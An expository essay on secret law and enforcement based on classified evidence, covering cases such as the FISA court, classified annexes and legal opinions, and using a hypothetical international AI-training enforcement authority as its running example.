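# Secret law and cleared overseers: checking enforcement that rests on classified evidence

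## What it means to enforce on classified evidence

Governments sometimes freeze a bank account, close a business or bar a company from public contracts based on evidence that they will not show to the people affected. The evidence is classified, meaning the law restricts it to approved people because its release could harm national security. In an ordinary case, the accused party can read the evidence and dispute it before a judge, and the public can watch. Most of these safeguards are lost when the evidence is classified. Governments have tried to make up for this with secret courts, security-cleared lawyers, committees of legislators and small oversight boards.

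The same problem would arise for AI under proposals for an enforcement authority, an international body with power to detect and stop prohibited AI development. No such body exists, but if one did, some of its information would probably come from informants and intercepted messages.

Imagine that states have created an international authority to enforce limits on AI training, and that a member state's intelligence service brings it two pieces of evidence about a company's data centre. An engineer who works there has secretly reported that the company is training a prohibited kind of AI model, and an intercepted message between two managers seems to confirm the report. The authority orders the company to shut the data centre within two days. When the company's lawyers ask why, the authority tells them only that the order is lawful.

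The company may well be guilty. Or the engineer may have misread a permitted training run, or the managers may have meant some other project, or a competitor may have paid the engineer to lie. The company doesn't know what the authority thinks it is training, so it cannot tell which mistake to correct.

### What can be secret

The authority in the data-centre case can keep four things to itself: the rule, the facts, its reasoning, and the existence of the order.

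When the rule is secret ("secret law"), the company cannot know which training is prohibited and may have broken the rule in good faith. Publishing the rule solves that problem, but if the facts remain secret, the company still cannot answer the charge. Secret reasoning is easier to overlook. The authority might publish its rule and admit it had an informant, yet not explain how much weight it gave the engineer's word or why it closed the whole building instead of sending inspectors. In *Secret Reason-Giving*, the American law professor Ashley Deeks argues that public reasons improve decisions, deter abuse and keep officials closer to the legal standard. Officials who write their reasons only for one another lose at least part of that discipline.

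In a real case from Canada, the government publicly gave neither the facts nor the reasoning behind its decision. In November 2024 the Government of Canada (2024) ordered TikTok Technology Canada, the local arm of the Chinese-owned video app, to wind up its business, citing national security risks that it did not describe. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), a script of answers for the responsible minister, attributed the decision to a security review and advice from the intelligence services, and cited confidentiality rules as the reason for not saying more. The news outlet The Logic reported that the minister's office did not answer questions about which risks it had found or why Canadians could go on using the app. The government may have told the company more in private.

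Even the existence of an order can be secret. Canada's industry minister has discretion over whether to announce the outcome of such orders at all, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *National security decisions*. A British judge went further in September 2023, after someone working for the government mistakenly released a dataset with details of more than 33,000 people who had applied to move to the UK from Afghanistan after the Taliban took power. The judge forbade everyone who knew of the leak to disclose either the leak or the injunction itself. The public learned of both almost two years later, with the High Court of England and Wales' judgment in *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Ltd and others* (2025).

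The legal scholar David Pozen calls a secret "deep" when a small group of officials hides its existence, so that outsiders do not know to ask about it. Deeks (2020), in *Secrecy Surrogates*, agrees with Pozen that a democracy should prefer shallow secrets, which are known to more people and more kinds of people. If an enforcement order were a deep secret, the company that received it could not tell its customers why its machines had stopped.

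### Classification, clearance and hearing one side

An authorised official decides whether to classify information. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the American rules, requires that official to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. Information is labelled Confidential if the expected result is damage to national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. In cases of significant doubt, officials are supposed to leave the information unclassified.

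Clearance is official approval to see classified material. A reader must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know" the particular information. Getting clearance is also slow. The AI company Anthropic was vetted for 18 months before it received a Top Secret clearance for its facilities, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A company with two days to shut a data centre could not get its lawyers cleared in time to read the file. A cleared overseer is a person or body outside the enforcing agency that already has approval to see classified material so that it can check the agency.

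The usual reason for keeping evidence secret is to protect sources and methods, meaning the informants, intercepts and techniques by which an agency obtained it. The content alone would often do no harm, but disclosing it usually reveals its origin. If the authority quotes the managers' message, the managers learn that someone is reading that channel and stop using it. If only five people knew about the training run, an accurate summary of the engineer's report narrows the possible sources to those five.

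The authority shows its evidence to a judge ex parte, meaning that the judge hears from the authority but not from the affected party. The authority's lawyers present the evidence, such as a report or an intercept, and answer whatever the judge thinks to ask. Police get search warrants in much the same way, and few people object, because a suspect who goes to trial can contest the evidence there. When the evidence is classified, the affected party may never get a chance to contest it.

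### The case for secrecy

Informants can be killed when they are exposed. *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, recounts that Ames, a CIA officer, began spying for the Soviet Union in April 1985 and admitted, on pleading guilty in 1994, to betraying virtually every Soviet agent he knew of. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, ten sources were executed and about a hundred operations were compromised. Ames was not always solely to blame. Time's *Victims of Aldrich Ames* reports that the CIA concluded another of its officers had already betrayed Adolf Tolkachev, whom the Soviet authorities executed in 1986.

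This is a strong argument, but it applies to the authority's own staff as much as to anyone sent to check them. A cleared insider gave those names away, not a court or oversight board. Ames headed the branch that looked for security problems in the CIA's Soviet operations, and he went undetected for nine years. Each additional person who reads the engineer's name is another who might sell it.

Warning a target also gives it time to evade enforcement. If the managers of the data centre learn what the authority suspects, they can copy the half-trained model to machines in another country within a day, or add chips and try to finish the run. American courts accept a version of this argument in terrorism cases. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the example of "asset flight", in which a suspected terrorist group moves its money before the government can freeze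 it. Such a risk can justify acting first and hearing the other side afterwards. But it justifies only a delay, because surprise is no longer needed once the machines are off.

An explanation can also teach people how to do the forbidden thing. If the authority announces that it closed the data centre because a particular training method yields a model that can design pathogens, it tells every other laboratory which method to try. Weapons secrets raise the same difficulty. Under the Obama administration's order, classification normally lasts ten years and at most 25, but officials may exceed those limits for information that would reveal a human source or the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. The order treats these secrets as ones that stay sensitive for longer than most. An authority that took the same view could protect the engineer's identity and the training method for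 a very long time and still owe the company an account of much of the rest soon after the shutdown.

### The case against it

The simplest objection to enforcing on classified evidence is that nobody corrects the errors. In early 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or compromise the systems they sell into. The company had refused to let the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The government set out its entire rationale in a four-page memorandum. It mainly feared that Anthropic might disable or alter a model during a military operation. Anthropic first saw the factual basis for the designation during its lawsuit. Its executives then stated in declarations that the company has no access to a model once the department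 has deployed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that Anthropic could readily have cleared up the misunderstanding beforehand.

The government had filed the entire record on the court's public docket. If officials had classified the memorandum, the people who knew how Claude is deployed would never have seen the claim that needed correcting, and a judge reading it alone would have had little reason to doubt it.

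The open record also let the judge compare the official reason with what officials had said and done. Days before the designation, the secretary of war had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security. Just after it, the department was still pursuing a contract with the company. The judge found that the government had acted to punish a critic. But on September 25, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different statute, holding that the secretary had stayed within the limits of the statute and the Constitution. The panel was divided, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. The finding of pretext is contested, so the technical error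 is the less disputed example, since the government stopped defending that claim in the California case.

Unless the government can show a particular need for urgency, that California ruling requires it, at a minimum, to notify an organisation before labelling it a national security risk, disclose the unclassified material it relies on, and allow a written rebuttal. These protections would help very little in the data-centre case, because all the material is classified.

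The Afghan injunction is a harder case, since cleared people did examine the evidence and the order still lasted. The Ministry of Defence assessed that news of the leak would send the Taliban looking for the dataset, and that thousands of people could be killed or injured. Mr Justice Chamberlain accepted this in November 2023 but warned of a "scrutiny vacuum". In a passage quoted by The Independent, he considered it axiomatic that decisions open to public and parliamentary scrutiny are more legitimate than secret ones and likely to be better. In spring 2024, after lawyers had questioned a ministry witness behind closed doors, he decided to lift the order, partly because it might be endangering some of the people it was meant to protect. The Court of Appeal reinstated it that July.

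The injunction ended because of a review by a retired civil servant, which reached the judge in June 2025. The reviewer concluded that obtaining the dataset was unlikely to change anyone's exposure much, given how much other data was already available. The judge thought this fundamentally undermined the evidence he and the Court of Appeal had relied on. The fear may still have been reasonable in 2023, but by the time of the review the government had offered relocation to about 20,000 people, through a programme costing several billion pounds, without any public debate. The High Court of England and Wales left it to others to consider whether judges are right to give such assessments so much weight.

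Secrecy also leaves people unable to adjust their conduct. In January 2026 a court set aside the Canadian order against TikTok with the consent of both sides, as the law firm Cassels' *More Time on the Clock for TikTok* (2026) explains. Two months later, the minister let the company stay in return for binding commitments, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Joly’s statement on the outcome of the further national security review* (2026). TikTok promised tighter control over access to Canadians' data and stronger protection for minors, and accepted an independent monitor to audit the data controls. Nobody reading the 2024 announcement could have worked out what terms the government would accept, so other foreign-owned firms could not follow them to avoid a similar order.

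American officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. The Obama administration wrote that ban into its classification order, and Deeks takes such language as a sign that officials had done these things before. Outsiders have trouble invoking the ban because they can ask an agency to review a document for release only if they know it exists, and the agency may refuse to confirm or deny its existence when that fact is itself classified. Much of the damage from secrecy occurs without bad faith. When fewer people see a decision, fewer press for an explanation, and Deeks adds in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink.

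### Who looks in the public's place

If the public cannot see the evidence, someone else has to look at it on the public's behalf. Deeks calls such people surrogates. Courts examine the evidence in private and can approve a measure or strike it down. Legislative committees question the agencies in secret session and can change the laws and budgets those agencies work under. Independent cleared bodies, usually small boards outside the enforcing agency, read its files and report what they find.

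Deeks lists leakers and whistleblowers, but not oversight boards, among the traditional surrogates, and mentions the main American board, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, only in a footnote for reasons of space. Leaks sometimes expose abuses, but an institution cannot be designed to depend on them. In the data-centre case, the judge, the legislator and the board member all depend on the authority for the file, and none of them can put the engineer's story to the company without putting the engineer at risk.

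## Secret law and how it differs from secret evidence

In *Classified Legislation* (2016), the law professor Dakota Rudesill defines secret law as "legal authorities that require compliance that are classified or otherwise unpublished". Rudesill uses the term neutrally, for sensible rules as well as abusive ones. Most of what American scholars call secret law consists of memoranda, directives and budget tables that tell officials what they may do in areas such as surveillance and drone strikes. These documents do not govern the public directly.

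Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, counts a document as law, whatever its title, if it sets out general rules or principles and the relevant officials regard it as binding. A memorandum on when agents may open a suspect's post would qualify, but an order to open one suspect's post would not. Goitein (2016), in *The New Era of Secret Law*, a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, counts any government pronouncement that sets a standard for future conduct and that officials treat as binding, even if the standard turns out to govern only one action.

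In the data-centre case, the shutdown order requires compliance, so Rudesill's definition, read literally, would make it secret law if the authority never published it. Manes would keep the term for the training limit behind the order, because the order directs only a single act. Manes's usage is more helpful because hidden rules and hidden orders cause different harms and need different remedies.

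All three writers call a law secret when the government withholds it from the general public, even if legislators and judges have read it. Manes includes court opinions that telephone company lawyers with security clearances have seen, because those lawyers are not allowed to share them.

### Rule, interpretation, evidence and outcome

A secret rule is one whose text the public cannot read. For years, the US government used secret rules for its No-Fly List, which names people who may not fly in US airspace. It would not disclose the criteria for adding a person to the list or removing them.

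A secret interpretation hides what officials take a public law to mean. The Patriot Act, the American counter-terrorism law of 2001, let the government obtain records relevant to an investigation, and from 2006 a secret court interpreted this to cover essentially anyone's phone records. Goitein points out that the published law then misleads the public. Someone who relies on the statute may be worse off than someone who finds no published law.

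Secret evidence hides the facts of a case, and a secret outcome hides the decision, as with the Afghan injunction. Manes observes that people accept a search warrant issued under seal, but would find it intolerable if the law on when police may search were also sealed.

Rudesill argues in Just Security's *It's Time to Come to Terms With Secret Law* that a democracy can tolerate more secrecy about facts than about law, because a fact does not oblige or empower anyone. A secret rule also governs a whole class of cases, often for many years. The usual reason for secrecy, protecting sources and methods, seldom applies to a general rule. Goitein notes that regulations do not contain the names, dates and targets of operations. Legal opinions often mix such details with legal analysis, but lawyers who know they must publish can keep the two apart.

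The argument for secrecy is stronger when people could evade a rule by knowing exactly what it prohibits. Suppose the authority prohibits any model that scores above a certain level on a test of weapons knowledge. If it published the questions, a company could train its model to score just below the limit. A classified benchmark may therefore be better justified than most secret rules, though the company still needs to know that the benchmark exists and roughly what it measures.

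### Shallow and deep secrets

In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) borrows the distinction between deep secrets and shallow ones, which outsiders at least know exist, from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who applied it to dealings between private people. Government secrecy involves more than two people, so Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, known only to the agency's leaders and a few people in the White House. Telling several Justice Department lawyers would barely increase the number who know, but their main job is to enforce the law, which prohibits such killings, so they might well object and get the plot called off.

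Administrations have kept legal questions from the officials who would normally answer them. Under President George W. Bush, the Justice Department refused to show the National Security Agency's general counsel the legal justification for the agency's warrantless surveillance. Goitein also cites a New York Times report that four lawyers worked out the legal case for the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden and were not allowed to consult the attorney general.

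Rudesill argues that in the American system only the executive branch can make deeply secret law. Congress and the surveillance court write rules for others to follow, so they have to share them, and they give the public some notice that the rules exist. The executive can write a rule for itself and have its own staff carry it out without telling anyone else. A global enforcement authority that both set the training limits and employed the inspectors would have the same ability.

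Pozen concedes that, at a high enough level of generality, hardly anything is a deep secret, since everybody knows that intelligence agencies spy. An authority could announce that it "maintains certain confidential rules" and claim that all its secrets were now shallow. Such a notice would be useful only if a company or legislator could learn enough from it to know what to ask for.

### The argument that law must be public

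The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed eight requirements for a system of law, including promulgation, which means making the rules known. The argument for promulgation starts from the purpose of law, which is to give people rules they are obliged to follow. In a passage quoted in the blog post *On Secret Law* (2016), Rudesill traces this idea to Thomas Aquinas, who called law "a rule and measure". People can follow a rule only if they can find out what it is, so a government that punishes them under a hidden rule has given them no way to avoid the punishment. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that the emperor Caligula had his laws written in tiny letters and hung on high pillars to trap people.

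So far the argument covers only rules that the public must obey. A memorandum that tells soldiers whom they may shoot does not trap people into breaking rules they could not read, as Caligula's laws did. To cover the memorandum, the argument needs the further premise that citizens in a democracy are entitled to decide what rules their government operates under. They cannot oppose, amend or vote on a rule they have never heard of, so the government must publish the rules it follows as well as the ones it imposes. The philosopher Christopher Kutz also ties publicity to citizens' understanding of their own political community. Goitein similarly argues that law is meant to express a society's values and that secret law alienates people from the society they live in.

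In a passage quoted in Benjamin's *The Many Faces of Secrecy* (2017), Fuller accepted that a legislature might have to hide the details of spending on a new weapon. But he could conceive of no emergency that would justify hiding a law that created a new crime or changed the requirements for a valid will. Manes declines to make publicity part of the definition of law, because that would settle by definition whether secret law can ever be legitimate.

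Donesa (2014), in *Is "Secret Law" Really Either?*, rejects the label for the best-known American example, the phone-records programme. Donesa, who worked on these powers as chief counsel to the House of Representatives' intelligence committee, points out that the disputed provision was in the Patriot Act from the start. Congress passed the act without a classified annex or a closed session, and people argued about the provision in public for years. Parts of all three branches of government were "fully witting" of the programme and approved it. Legislators often understand the same statute differently, but it is still law. Donesa sees the dispute as mainly about interpretation and congressional oversight.

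Donesa is right that the rule was public, but the critics object to the interpretation, which had the same legal force while it lasted. His own history partly supports them. The government began collecting the records in October 2001 on presidential authority and moved the programme under the surveillance statute only in May 2006. In the early years it relied partly on Congress's authorisation to use military force after the September 11 attacks. Donesa writes in a footnote that if there was a secret law behind the programme, it was that authorisation, because officials had read it so broadly. People in all three branches knew, which answers the charge that one office acted alone, but voters could not object to a reading they had never seen.

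Another reply, that rules binding only officials need no general publication, holds only for rules that have little effect on the public. Legal theorists distinguish rules of conduct, which govern how the public behaves, from decision rules, which govern how officials respond, and a citizen can obey the rules of conduct without reading the decision rules. That may justify leaving unpublished a rule about which form an analyst should fill in, but the criteria for the No-Fly List also bind only officials, and they determine whether a traveller can board a plane. Similarly, a rule that the authority may close a data centre on the word of one informant would bind only the authority's staff, but the company would have good reason to contest it.

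Some rules would defeat their own purpose if the government published them. MacIntosh argues in *Logically Private Laws* (2018) that certain laws could be legitimate and effective only if kept secret. Rudesill's example is the date price controls take effect, since sellers who knew it would presumably raise prices the day before. But this justifies hiding only one detail for a short time, and the government can still announce that controls are coming.

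Deeks offers a more modest defence, that officials benefit from writing down their reasons even in secret, because they know that colleagues, later administrations, foreign allies and perhaps one day the public will judge what they wrote. This probably improves many decisions, but it did not prevent the "torture memos" of the early 2000s, in which Justice Department lawyers argued in detail that the laws against torture did not bind officials interrogating suspected members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban.

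### Opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel

The torture memos came from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that tells the president and the agencies what the law allows. Its formal opinions bind the executive branch unless the attorney general or the president overrules them. They are general, officials treat them as binding, and they set a standard for future conduct, so they count as law on all three definitions. At least a fifth of the opinions the office issued between 1998 and 2013 were classified, according to records Goitein's institute obtained. At least 74 opinions, memoranda and letters from 2002 to 2009 were still entirely classified in 2016. Their subjects included detention and the law of armed conflict.

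The legal opinion on the American strikes against suspected drug boats is a current example. In the summer of 2025 President Trump authorised military force against foreign criminal groups that the government had designated as terrorist organisations. The secretary of defense then ordered lethal strikes on suspected drug-trafficking vessels, reportedly without requiring the military to identify anyone on board. The strikes began on September 2, and the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on their legal authority three days later. By the end of September 2026 the strikes had killed 234 people, as Klasfeld (2026) reports in *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo*.

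The government had not released the opinion by October 27, 2026, the date of the latest ruling in a lawsuit over it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and two other groups had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The Justice Department withheld all of it, partly because it was classified. On September 30, Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected the government's claims that the opinion was protected as internal deliberation or as a lawyer's advice to a client. The ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo Secret* (2026) quotes his finding that the Defense Department had treated the opinion "as its effective law and policy governing the boat strikes".

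Despite that finding, the judge held that a separate privilege, for communications with the president, might still protect the whole opinion if officials had not circulated it much beyond the president's inner circle. He ordered the government to show him privately who had seen it. The government objected that circulating the opinion within the executive branch could never waive the privilege, and that giving the judge the information would violate the separation of powers. In *Opinion & Order*, Engelmayer (2026) called each argument "baseless" and refused to withdraw the order. American law may therefore let the president keep a document secret even after a court has found that it functions as law.

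In Pozen's terms, the opinion is a fairly shallow secret. Officials have mentioned it in public, and members of Congress have had access to it. Some of those members criticised its reasoning and called for its release. The secrecy now mainly hides from the public how the government interprets existing law to permit the killings. Publishing the opinion would not reveal the military's evidence about any particular boat. Someone whose relative died in a strike would need both the legal interpretation and that evidence.

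### Classified annexes to intelligence bills

Congress makes secret law too. Until the 1970s it generally passed vaguely worded statutes and explained in confidential letters what the money was for. After congressional investigations exposed intelligence abuses in that decade, legislators wanted firmer control over secret programmes and began attaching classified documents, usually called annexes, to the reports on their yearly intelligence and defence bills. An annex typically contains tables of budgets and staff numbers, explanations, and instructions to the agencies.

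The president signs the bill but not the annex, so Congress adds a provision to the public statute that gives some or all of the annex legal force. Rudesill counted 124 such provisions in 68 statutes over 36 years. Congress passed more of them between 2011 and 2015 than between 1977 and 1992. No annex has ever been published, even with passages blacked out. Members of Congress can read the annexes in a secure room, but few do.

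Robert Litt, then general counsel to the director of national intelligence, disputed that the annexes are law after the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists described them as secret law. He wrote to the Federation that in the annexes to intelligence bills, only the schedule of authorised amounts has legal force. The rest, he said, explains the committee's views, and agencies ordinarily follow it out of respect for Congress. The Federation accepted the correction in *ODNI: Annexes to Intelligence Bills are not "Secret Law"*. A staff member on one of the intelligence committees agreed with Litt on the technical point but added that the committees regard the rest as "binding in practical terms" and that the executive branch does follow it.

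Litt's objection narrows the claim but does not refute it. He grants that the schedules are law, and his letter concerned intelligence bills, whereas Rudesill found that the defence authorisation acts for 1991 to 2002 gave legal force to their entire annexes. The rest of the dispute depends on how law is defined. If law means whatever a statute has formally adopted, most of an intelligence annex is not law. Under Manes's test, the answer depends on whether agency officials feel bound by the instructions or merely think it wise to follow them, and Litt and the committee's employee seem to disagree about that. The test also fits the schedules poorly, because a sum of money for one programme is hardly a general rule, yet everyone accepts the schedules as law.

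### Proposed limits

Manes suggests judging a secret law by its effects on outsiders, how unforeseeable it is, how much detail the government discloses, how long the secrecy will last and how deep the secrecy is. The boat-strikes opinion has extreme effects on outsiders, though its secrecy is shallow. The annexes are publicly known to exist and mostly instruct agencies, but their contents stay secret for decades. Different limits would help in the two cases.

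Rudesill and Goitein both want the government to tell the public whenever it makes secret law. Rudesill calls such notices "bell ringers." The Justice Department, for example, would post that it had issued a new secret opinion, and citizens could ask Congress to review it. Goitein proposes a public index of secret rules and interpretations, listed by date and general subject. Manes holds that the scope of secret law should never be secret. These measures turn deep secrets into shallow ones, but only for rules and interpretations. They would not disclose the evidence in any individual case, and an index of rules would not list the orders issued under them. An enforcement authority could also publish a count of its orders, but these proposals do not include that.

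Automatic expiry also works on rules and interpretations. Goitein would end their secrecy after four years unless a committee of senior officials from several agencies unanimously agreed to renew it. Secrecy could be renewed at most twice, so no law would stay secret for more than twelve years. Rudesill's *How Americans Can Regulate Secret Lawmaking by the U.S. Government* proposes that secret laws either lapse or become public after a fairly short time, such as four years. Expiry would prevent a new administration from inheriting old secret rules without having to look at them. But it would come too late for anyone already affected, including the company, whose model would be worthless four years after the shutdown.

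A ban on secret crimes is the strictest of the limits and has the widest support, since even Fuller, who tolerated secret weapons budgets, insisted on it. In Rudesill's version, neither secret rules nor secret interpretations may create crimes, widen existing ones or impose other duties on the public. An enforcement authority that accepted this principle would have to publish its training limits, because companies must obey them. Goitein would go further and prohibit any secret interpretation that exempts the executive from a statute or stretches its words beyond their ordinary meaning. The boat-strikes opinion might well be such an interpretation, since it reportedly claims to shield those who carry out the strikes from prosecution for what would otherwise be homicide.

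Rudesill would also give Congress access to all secret law, so that legislators know the existing law when they change it. Goitein would have the executive share its secret law immediately with the other branches and with independent oversight bodies. These proposals, too, concern rules and interpretations. The annexes have gone mostly unread, which suggests that access alone may not achieve much. Manes would have courts reject secret law unless Congress had clearly authorised it, which would at least force a public vote on the practice.

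None of these limits was designed for secret evidence. Rudesill, for example, wants the government to explain the legal basis of its secret activities only as far as it can without revealing classified facts. Even with all of them in force, the company could read the training limit, learn that a secret interpretation of it existed and ask a legislator to examine that interpretation, but it would still not know that an engineer had accused it of anything.

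## The US surveillance court and its secret rulings

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court issued the secret interpretation of the Patriot Act that let officials collect essentially anyone's phone records. Congress created the court in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), after investigators found that presidents of both parties had wiretapped activists and political opponents without warrants. Its judges have ruled on secret evidence with one side absent for more than four decades. Enough of their rulings are now public for outsiders to compare what the judges thought they were approving with what the agencies did.

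### Judges, filings and appeals

The chief justice of the United States picks the court's eleven judges from among federal trial judges, without needing anyone's confirmation. They serve for up to seven years while remaining on their usual courts, and take week-long turns on duty in Washington. Federal judges hold office for life, so an intelligence agency cannot get one dismissed for refusing a request. Critics worry more about one person choosing all the judges. In the summer of 2013, Republican presidents had first appointed ten of the eleven to the federal bench.

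To wiretap one person, the government must file an application that names or describes the target and proposes limits on what the agency does with information about Americans. An official swears to the facts in the application, and the attorney general approves it before it goes to the judge. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the phone line or account in question, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

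The judge hears the government's application ex parte. The government usually sends a draft about a week early, and the court's staff lawyers review it and question the Justice Department. The staff lawyers may be good at finding gaps, but they work for the judge and have no duty to argue for the target, who normally never learns of the case.

When a judge refuses an application, the government can appeal to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, whose three judges the chief justice also picks. That court heard its first case in 2002, 24 years after Congress created it. A mistaken approval rarely reaches that court, because the one person with a reason to appeal does not know about it. A company that receives an order may object on its customers' behalf, but at its own expense. Yahoo did so in 2007 and 2008 and lost in both courts, after the government had asked for a fine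 of at least $250,000 a day.

### From single targets to whole programmes

The 1978 law was designed for a separate application for each target. After the September 11 attacks, the government began asking the court to approve entire programmes. In 2004 a judge allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect data about internet messages in bulk, and in 2006 another did the same for phone records.

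Congress made programme approval routine in 2008, when it added section 702 to FISA. The section let the agencies collect, from American companies, the emails, texts and calls of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence sent the court a certification and their procedures for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching the collected messages. The court could order changes or approve the package for up to a year. The agencies targeted about 268,000 foreigners under section 702 in 2023.

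A judge who reviews a certification therefore checks the rules but never sees the evidence about most of the targets. If the enforcement authority's judges approved its inspection procedures once a year, they might never read the engineer's report about the data centre. They would rely on the authority's account of how its staff applied the procedures.

### The telephone-records case

In May 2006 Judge Malcolm Howard ordered phone companies to give the NSA records of all their customers' calls, every day. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records if it had reasonable grounds to believe they were "relevant to an authorized investigation".

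Nearly all of those calls had nothing to do with terrorism. The government argued that the records were relevant as a whole because analysts who learn a suspect's number want to trace the suspect's past contacts, and they need a store of everyone's calls to search since nobody can tell beforehand which calls will matter. This reasoning puts no obvious limit on how much the government could collect. In practice, however, the agency was getting less than 30% of American call data because it had not kept up with mobile phones, the Washington Post reported in 2014.

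The court tried to compensate for the breadth of the collection by restricting its use. An analyst could start a search only from a number reasonably suspected of a link to certain terrorist groups, but could then follow its contacts outward for three steps. The agency searched from fewer than 300 numbers in 2012, but even one search could expose many people's records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) later calculated that if every number had 75 new contacts, a search would reach 75 numbers at the first step, 5,625 at the second and more than 420,000 at the third.

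In January 2009 the government told the court that the NSA had been comparing each day's new records with an "alert list" of nearly 18,000 numbers, only about 2,000 of which met the standard of suspicion. The agency had previously told the judges that all of them did. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the restriction on searches, the programme's central safeguard, had "never functioned effectively", and for several months he made the agency seek approval for each search. The court had renewed the programme for almost three years based on a false description, and it found out only because the Justice Department told it.

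Judge Howard's order did not explain why everyone's records were relevant. Neither did the orders that renewed it about every 90 days, although fourteen judges had approved the programme a total of 34 times by the summer of 2013. That June, The Guardian published one of the orders, leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. In August, more than seven years after the first order, Judge Claire Eagan wrote the court's first full explanation and noted that no phone company had ever challenged an order.

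PCLOB concluded in January 2014, by three votes to two, that section 215 did not authorise the programme. The majority objected that the records had no connection to any particular investigation when the government collected them, and that calling all of them relevant made the word meaningless. The statute also allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records, and it had no provision for making companies hand over new records every day. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome.

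In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, reached the same conclusion in *ACLU v. Clapper*. It called the government's concept of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". The government argued that Congress had accepted this interpretation by renewing section 215 in 2010 and 2011. The judges disagreed, because legislators cannot be presumed to endorse a reading that many of them, and the public, did not know about. The ACLU could sue only because the leaked order was addressed to its phone company, Verizon.

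Other judges who heard both sides agreed with the secret court, so it is not clear that the court erred because it heard only one. The trial judge in the ACLU's case had ruled for the government, and two of PCLOB's five members dissented on the law. In June 2015 Judge Michael Mosman of the surveillance court considered the Second Circuit's decision, disagreed with it and let the collection continue through a transition period. The better criticism is that the court answered a hard legal question for a whole country without writing down its reasons, and that nobody with an interest in a different answer could ask it to reconsider.

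### Approval rates

From 1979 to 2012 the court approved almost 34,000 applications and rejected about a dozen. Critics took this as proof that the court was a rubber stamp. Judge Walton, then its presiding judge, replied in letters to the Senate in 2013 that the figures counted only final applications. The government often amended or dropped a draft after hearing that a judge was likely to refuse it. When the court kept count from July to September 2013, it found that it had prompted substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters before it.

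Since 2015 the federal courts' administrative office has published its own figures, which also count drafts that the government withdrew after a warning from the court. Of 1,614 applications in 2017, the court granted 1,147 as submitted and 391 with changes. It refused 50 in part and 26 completely. The court therefore refused only 1.6% of applications outright, but it changed or refused at least part of 29%.

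Walton also pointed out that ordinary courts rarely refuse a criminal wiretap. They turned down five of more than 13,000 applications between 2008 and 2012. The comparison is fair but limited, because a bad criminal wiretap is more likely to be exposed at the suspect's trial.

The corrected figures show that judges read the applications and push back, but not that the applications were true. Between October 2016 and June 2017 the court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the four contained 17 significant errors and omissions. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had been approved as a contact of another American intelligence agency, which made some of his dealings with Russians look more innocent. The department later conceded that at least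 two of the four orders were invalid. Page could have supplied the missing fact in a sentence, just as Anthropic could have corrected the government's mistake about its access to deployed models.

Programme approvals make the rate even less informative, because a yearly section 702 certification counts as one approval whether it covers ten targets or hundreds of thousands.

### The repairs of 2015 and 2024

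Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in June 2015, less than a month after the Second Circuit's ruling. The act ended bulk collection of phone records under section 215 by making the government request records using a specific search term, such as a person or an account. It also required the court to keep a panel of at least five outside lawyers with access to classified material. A lawyer in this role is called an amicus (plural amici), short for the Latin for "friend of the court". The court had to appoint one when a case raised a new or significant question of law, unless it found an appointment inappropriate.

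An amicus can make an argument that the judge would not otherwise hear, but does not represent the target and cannot ask the target what happened or appeal if the judge approves the surveillance. An amicus would have been well placed to dispute the meaning of "relevant" in 2006. The court appointed no amicus in Page's case, and one who saw only the FBI's file might also have missed the omission.

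The amici have had some success with legal questions. In 2018 they helped persuade the court that the FBI's rules for searching section 702 data were inadequate, partly because the bureau did not keep separate records of its searches for Americans.

Since 2024, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act has required the court to appoint at least one amicus whenever it reviews a section 702 certification, unless it finds that an appointment would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. The court appointed amici every time from then through the 2025 certifications, according to a 2026 PCLOB staff report, which lists appointment orders from July 2024, December 2024 and January 2025. The staff credit the amici with real influence. In 2025, amici warned that a proposed new category of collection would expose more information about Americans during the screening of foreign travellers, and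 the government narrowed what the NSA could share. The report appeared after the president had removed most of the board's members, but the appointments and the court's response are on the public record.

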